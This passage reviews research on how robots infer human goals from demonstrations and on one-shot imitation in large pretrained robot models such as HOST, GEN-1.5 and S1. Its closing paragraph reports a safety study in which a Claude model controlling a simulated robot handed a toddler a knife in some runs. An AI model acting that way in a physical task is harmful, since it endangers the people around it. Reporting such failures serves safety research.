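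Xie and colleagues write that robots in the real world will need a general mechanism by which people can convey goals to them. Their experiments concern arranging objects, ropes and navigation. The more ambitious idea, that a machine could learn human goals in general by the same route, rests on four premises:

1. People's goals share structure.
2. Demonstrations of other tasks reveal that structure.
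3. The new goal comes from the same distribution as the old ones.
4. People act nearly optimally for their goals.

Shared structure across tasks is the easiest assumption to accept. Xu and colleagues observe that a robot in a home should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people whatever its task. In their StarCraft experiment, the tasks shared structure by design. The demonstrations all used the same costs, 8 for an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt, so the main thing to infer in a new task was the destination.

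Whether other demonstrations reveal the structure depends on what varies between them. If the bowl stays in the same place in every training task, the robot can't tell whether the goal is the bowl or the spot, no matter how many tasks it sees. Some preferences may leave no trace in the demonstrations. If the demonstrators never worked near a child, for example, the robot has no evidence about how they would have behaved around one. Adding more tasks also doesn't necessarily help. When Liu and Zhang increased the number of tasks in the block-stacking data from two to four, success rose, but going from four to eight added little. In a lever-pulling task, extra tasks made almost no difference.

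The assumption of a common distribution held up in mild tests, where Xu and colleagues' method still worked with unfamiliar StarCraft images and in new houses. But the goals were still of familiar kinds, much as the imitation robots handled new objects with familiar motions. If someone has an unusual goal, like the person who wants the peach at the spot, a confident prior makes the method more likely to infer the wrong one.

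Even a correctly inferred goal may not carry over to a new environment. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse what an observer could learn from unlimited data. If the demonstrator follows one of the noisy-rationality models common in this field, little ambiguity remains as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee no longer holds when the dynamics change.

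Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and another gives 0 for A and 1 for B. The action's expected reward is 0.5 under both, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either. If the action later always leads to A, its expected reward becomes 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and Abate note that earlier researchers, who assumed that reward depends only on the current state and action, had shown that observing the demonstrator in several environments reduces the ambiguity about the reward function. Varied training tasks might help for the same reason.

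The weakest premise is that behaviour is near-optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs produce the same behaviour. The person with the peach may want it in the bowl and be competent, want it anywhere but the bowl and always choose the worst action, or want nothing and be acting out of habit. More observation cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict everything the person does.

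Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They prove that the perverse explanation, which reverses both the reward and the planner, is almost as simple as the sensible one, because the reversal adds only a few symbols to a program in a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture, with support from psychology, that the true explanation is complex, because it would have to specify each human bias and its strength. The empty explanation, with no goals at all, is therefore probably simpler than the true one.

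This result also applies to meta-learning, since demonstrations of other tasks are only more behaviour. Xu and colleagues' method avoids the problem by assuming that people follow the maximum-entropy model. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because no observation can establish them, but they do not think that needing them makes the problem hopeless. People routinely agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. Success labels and feedback also supply some, provided that the machine treats a person's "yes" as an honest and competent report.

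Skalse and Abate show that inference with noisy-rationality models is robust to several kinds of error about human behaviour, but not to even a slight error about the dynamics or about how heavily the person discounts the future. Either of those errors can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst-case results, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. However, Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Another group tried in 2019 to learn the model of human behaviour from data instead of assuming it, and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

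## One-shot imitation with large pretrained robot models

In 2018, Yu and colleagues expected that more data and a larger network would let a robot learn entirely new motions from one video. Later results support the prediction about data, but most newer systems don't use the gradient step that the early work relied on. *BC-Z* (2022), which Finn co-wrote, was an early example. Its policy took a written instruction or a video of a person as an additional input, and its weights stayed fixed when it attempted a new task.

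### Human video and diverse robot data

Finn returned to human video in December 2025 as a co-author of *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence had pretrained on many robot tasks. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset for particular tasks. Half of that dataset came from people doing something that the robot data did not cover, and the other half came from robots doing the most similar tasks available.

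| What only the human data showed | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of object from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour into two cartons | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of successful attempts. The third scores how many objects the robot put in the right place, and the fourth gives the robot's sorting accuracy. The robot data for the egg task showed eggs going into cartons but never being sorted, so without the human data the robot chose between the cartons at random.

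The researchers recorded about 14 hours of human activity, three to five hours per task, and updated the model's weights by training on it, so this was not one-shot imitation. Unlike the videos of 2018, the recordings also came with approximate actions. To get these, the researchers used software to track 17 points on the hands and converted the tracks into the format of the robot's arm movements. They did not estimate how far each hand was open, so the model learned from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

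Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with starting models pretrained on less varied robot data, or none. Adding human data did not help when the model had no robot pretraining or only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. It helped substantially with three quarters or more, and pretraining on other types of robot increased the benefit further. In egg sorting, more diverse pretraining made the human recordings more useful but did little for the model without them, presumably because nothing in the robot data indicated that colour mattered.

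The researchers' explanation is that diverse pretraining leads the network to represent human and robot recordings in similar ways. They averaged its internal activations for each input and plotted the results in two dimensions. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot recordings formed separate clusters, which overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. The benefit from human data grew with the overlap. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because diverse pretraining also changes much else in the network.

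### Demonstrations as prompts

Recent one-shot systems mostly use in-context learning. Like the 2017 network of Duan and colleagues, they keep their weights fixed and take the demonstration as an input, as a language model takes a prompt. In the earlier example with a red and a blue object, no gradient step would change the policy's weight w. Each time the policy chose an action, it would compute from the video which object had moved.

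Three groups reported systems of this kind in July and August 2026. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that follows a video of a person. The robotics companies Generalist and Skild AI published the other two reports, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* and *Introducing S1*.

| | HOST | GEN-1.5 | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Video of a person, with a text instruction | Video and recorded movements | Video, for instance of a person |
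| Training data | 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, plus 5,847 human videos | Activities in homes, warehouses and factories; hours not stated | 100,000 hours in the test reported here |
| Length | About 29 seconds to record | 3 to 12 seconds | Up to 10 minutes in the tasks shown |
| Result | 62% of attempts | 59% of attempts | 66% of steps |
| Comparison | 56% for the best model fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task | 83% after ten gradient steps | 9% for a model prompted with language |

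The tasks, robots and scoring all differ, so these percentages do not rank the systems.

Chen and colleagues tested HOST on 50 tasks that required skills absent from its training data, and it had some success on every one. The 62% is an average over a subset of those tasks, and the fine-tuned model's 56% appears to cover the same subset. Collecting 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning took four to five hours per task. After learning a new task, the fine-tuned models kept at most 43% of their original success rate on seven tasks they had already mastered. HOST's success rate on those seven tasks hardly changed, because its weights stayed the same.

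With enough demonstrations, fine-tuning can still outperform one-shot imitation. In Skild's experiments, a language-prompted model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's performance after one, but it reached 86% with 2,000. Fine-tuning is also still the standard commercial approach at Finn's company, Physical Intelligence. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October through which customers upload data and fine-tune the company's models for their own robots.

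GEN-1.5's ten test tasks were short and included opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. The model's input covers 30 seconds, including both the demonstration and the robot's recent observations. Generalist did not deliberately add the test tasks to the pretraining data, but it also did not limit the test to tasks missing from that data, so some may have been familiar to the model. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of data by April 2026, when the company released its previous model. The article also points out that a demonstration lasting a few seconds cannot teach a robot to grasp from scratch and can only show it what to do now.

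Generalist also adapted GEN-1.5 with gradient steps. The model reached the 83% in the table after ten steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, so the gain over 59% reflects more data as well as a different method. On the same data, prompting sometimes worked better than one to five gradient steps. Ordinary pretraining had produced the kind of starting weights that MAML was designed to find. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist infers that they slightly rearranged what the model already knew. These changes persist, whereas prompting, as eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* notes, does not change the weights. To repeat a prompted task later, the robot needs the demonstration again, so HOST stores its videos and retrieves the right one.

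S1's 66% success rate is an average per step. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so the next could be scored. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete a ten-step task without help only 1.6% of the time. Skild shows S1 carrying out long tasks such as potting a plant and making pour-over coffee, but gives no separate success rates for them.

The comparison with language prompting is more informative, because Skild trained both models on the same data with the same computing power and nearly the same architecture. After 1,000 hours of data, the language-prompted model scored 53% on familiar tasks and the demonstration-prompted model scored 43%. The demonstration-prompted model overtook it as the data grew, and at 100,000 hours it led by 57 points on unseen tasks. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) lists human videos, gloves, simulation and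 robots under human control as the sources of S1's pretraining data.

These results support the 2018 expectation about data. S1 dug into soil and flipped a pancake, though it had done neither in training. HOST improved steadily as Chen and colleagues gave it more robot recordings. The full set was about 66 times as large as the one Yu and colleagues had for their three kinds of task. None of the three reports isolates the effect of network size.

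### What the robot copies from a demonstration

In one of Skild's examples, the person in the video watered a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that. In another, the person filled a glass with juice, but the robot's glass was already nearly full, so the robot just topped it up. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, S1 did the same step with more control. Skild concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as a description of the goal.

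In the same post, Skild says S1 has an advantage over language prompting partly because a demonstration shows one way of doing the task, while an instruction allows many. Both claims can be true, but only if the model copies some details of the method and discards others. The video does not label the dropped egg as a mistake, so the model must have learned from other data that people rarely want egg on the counter.

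S1 also depends on the demonstrated method more than these examples suggest. Its success held up when Skild moved the objects or replaced them with others that served the same purpose, but fell significantly when the new arrangement required the robot to do half the actions with the opposite arm, although the goal was the same.

GEN-1.5 showed similar flexibility after fine-tuning. Generalist trained it on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush, and when given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. But models that had only learned to put one block in one bowl sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour. Generalist calls this physical common sense, though someone who wanted only one block moved might disagree. Both companies present these behaviours as selected examples and do not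 report how often they occur.

### How a model can ignore its demonstration

A network trained on demonstrations may not learn to use them. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2020), with Finn as last author, explained why in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. If the current observation already identifies the training task, a single fixed policy can solve all the training tasks without using the demonstration. With MAML, the starting weights then do well before the inner step, so training does little to make that step useful. The resulting policy performs well on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

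Suppose that whenever a sponge lies on the counter in the training data, the task is to wipe the counter. The robot can then identify the task from the sponge, without using the demonstration. If 95% of training scenes reveal the task this way, and the rest allow two equally likely tasks, a policy that ignores the demonstration still picks the right task 97.5% of the time. Learning to use the demonstration could improve that by at most 2.5 percentage points. If every scene allows four equally likely tasks, a policy that ignores the demonstration is right only 25% of the time.

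Yin and colleagues proposed penalising the information that the weights store about the training tasks. Robotics researchers have also addressed the problem through the training data. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) reports that prompting works better when the training scenes allow several tasks. In such scenes, the model can identify the intended task only by attending to the demonstration, which is also the reason Skild gives for wanting diverse data.

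Chen and colleagues found a related problem with timing. A person and a robot do the same task at different speeds, but earlier systems learned to predict the robot's movements over a fixed interval, regardless of what the video showed next. The researchers argue that this reduced the video to "passive context". A version of HOST that received the whole video in this way succeeded 21% of the time, compared with about 17% for the best models given only a text instruction, so the video added very little.

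HOST instead ties the prediction to the video. A separate network first matches each moment of the robot's recording to the same stage of the person's. If the person reaches for a peach in one second and the robot takes three, HOST has to predict the robot's next three seconds of movement for the next second of video. With a slower video of the same task, it would have to predict less movement, so the correct prediction depends on the video. When acting, HOST estimates how much of the demonstration it has completed, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and computes actions to bring that about.

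This change in the prediction target raised success from 45% to 62%. Showing the model only part of the video had already raised success from 21% to 29% when the part was chosen by elapsed time, and to 45% when it was chosen by progress through the task. More than half of the total gain therefore came from helping the model find the relevant part of the demonstration. A model that has learned to pay attention to a long video can still do badly because it cannot tell which part is relevant.

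### Does one-shot ability require explicit training?

Generalist reports that the ability emerged in GEN-1.5 without anyone training for it. Pretraining used continuous stretches of recorded activity, with no meta-learning loop and no demonstrations inserted as examples. Chen and colleagues did train HOST for it, using pairs of recordings of the same task, one as the demonstration and the other as the behaviour to predict. Skild also trained S1 for it, pretraining the model on episodes in which only a demonstration specified the task, and describes this pretraining as the outer loop of meta-learning. *Behavior Prompting Policy* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents a model designed specifically to take one human demonstration as a prompt.

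In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, a review of the year's results, Paxton (2026) writes that in-context learning does not seem to arise naturally in robot models the way it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. The word "often" allows for exceptions such as GEN-1.5, which Paxton counts among the most important results.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as training for one-shot imitation. One of Generalist's hypotheses is that physical work is repetitive. Someone packing small boxes may repeat the same movements several times in 30 seconds, and a model can predict the next repetition better by using the last one. Such data works like a demonstration followed by a test on the same task, although nobody arranged it that way. Retraining the model without the repetitive stretches would show how much they matter.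 Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a prompt also introduces a sudden jump in time that was absent from the pretraining data.

GEN-1.5 also had an easier problem in one respect, because its prompts normally included the demonstrator's recorded movements. It could follow a person's bare hands only in some cases. HOST and S1 learn from video of people and handle longer tasks, so explicit training may matter more for them. Skild's comparison does not settle the question, because Skild trained each model for its own type of prompt. Settling it would require training two models on the same recordings, only one of them with demonstrations as prompts, and then prompting both with demonstrations of new tasks. None of the three groups reports having done this.

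Results with general-purpose models provide some evidence that robot-specific training is unnecessary. Sina Tech's *看一遍就会* (2026) describes RoboICL, a method from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University that gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of what the robot has just done. The researchers leave Astra's weights unchanged and train no separate robot model for the task. According to the article, the system leads on several manipulation tests.

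Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, also note that general-purpose models have succeeded at robot tasks, but found that these models often misread their surroundings. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in simulations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved safely when the same situations were described in text, but Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs when it controlled the simulated robot.
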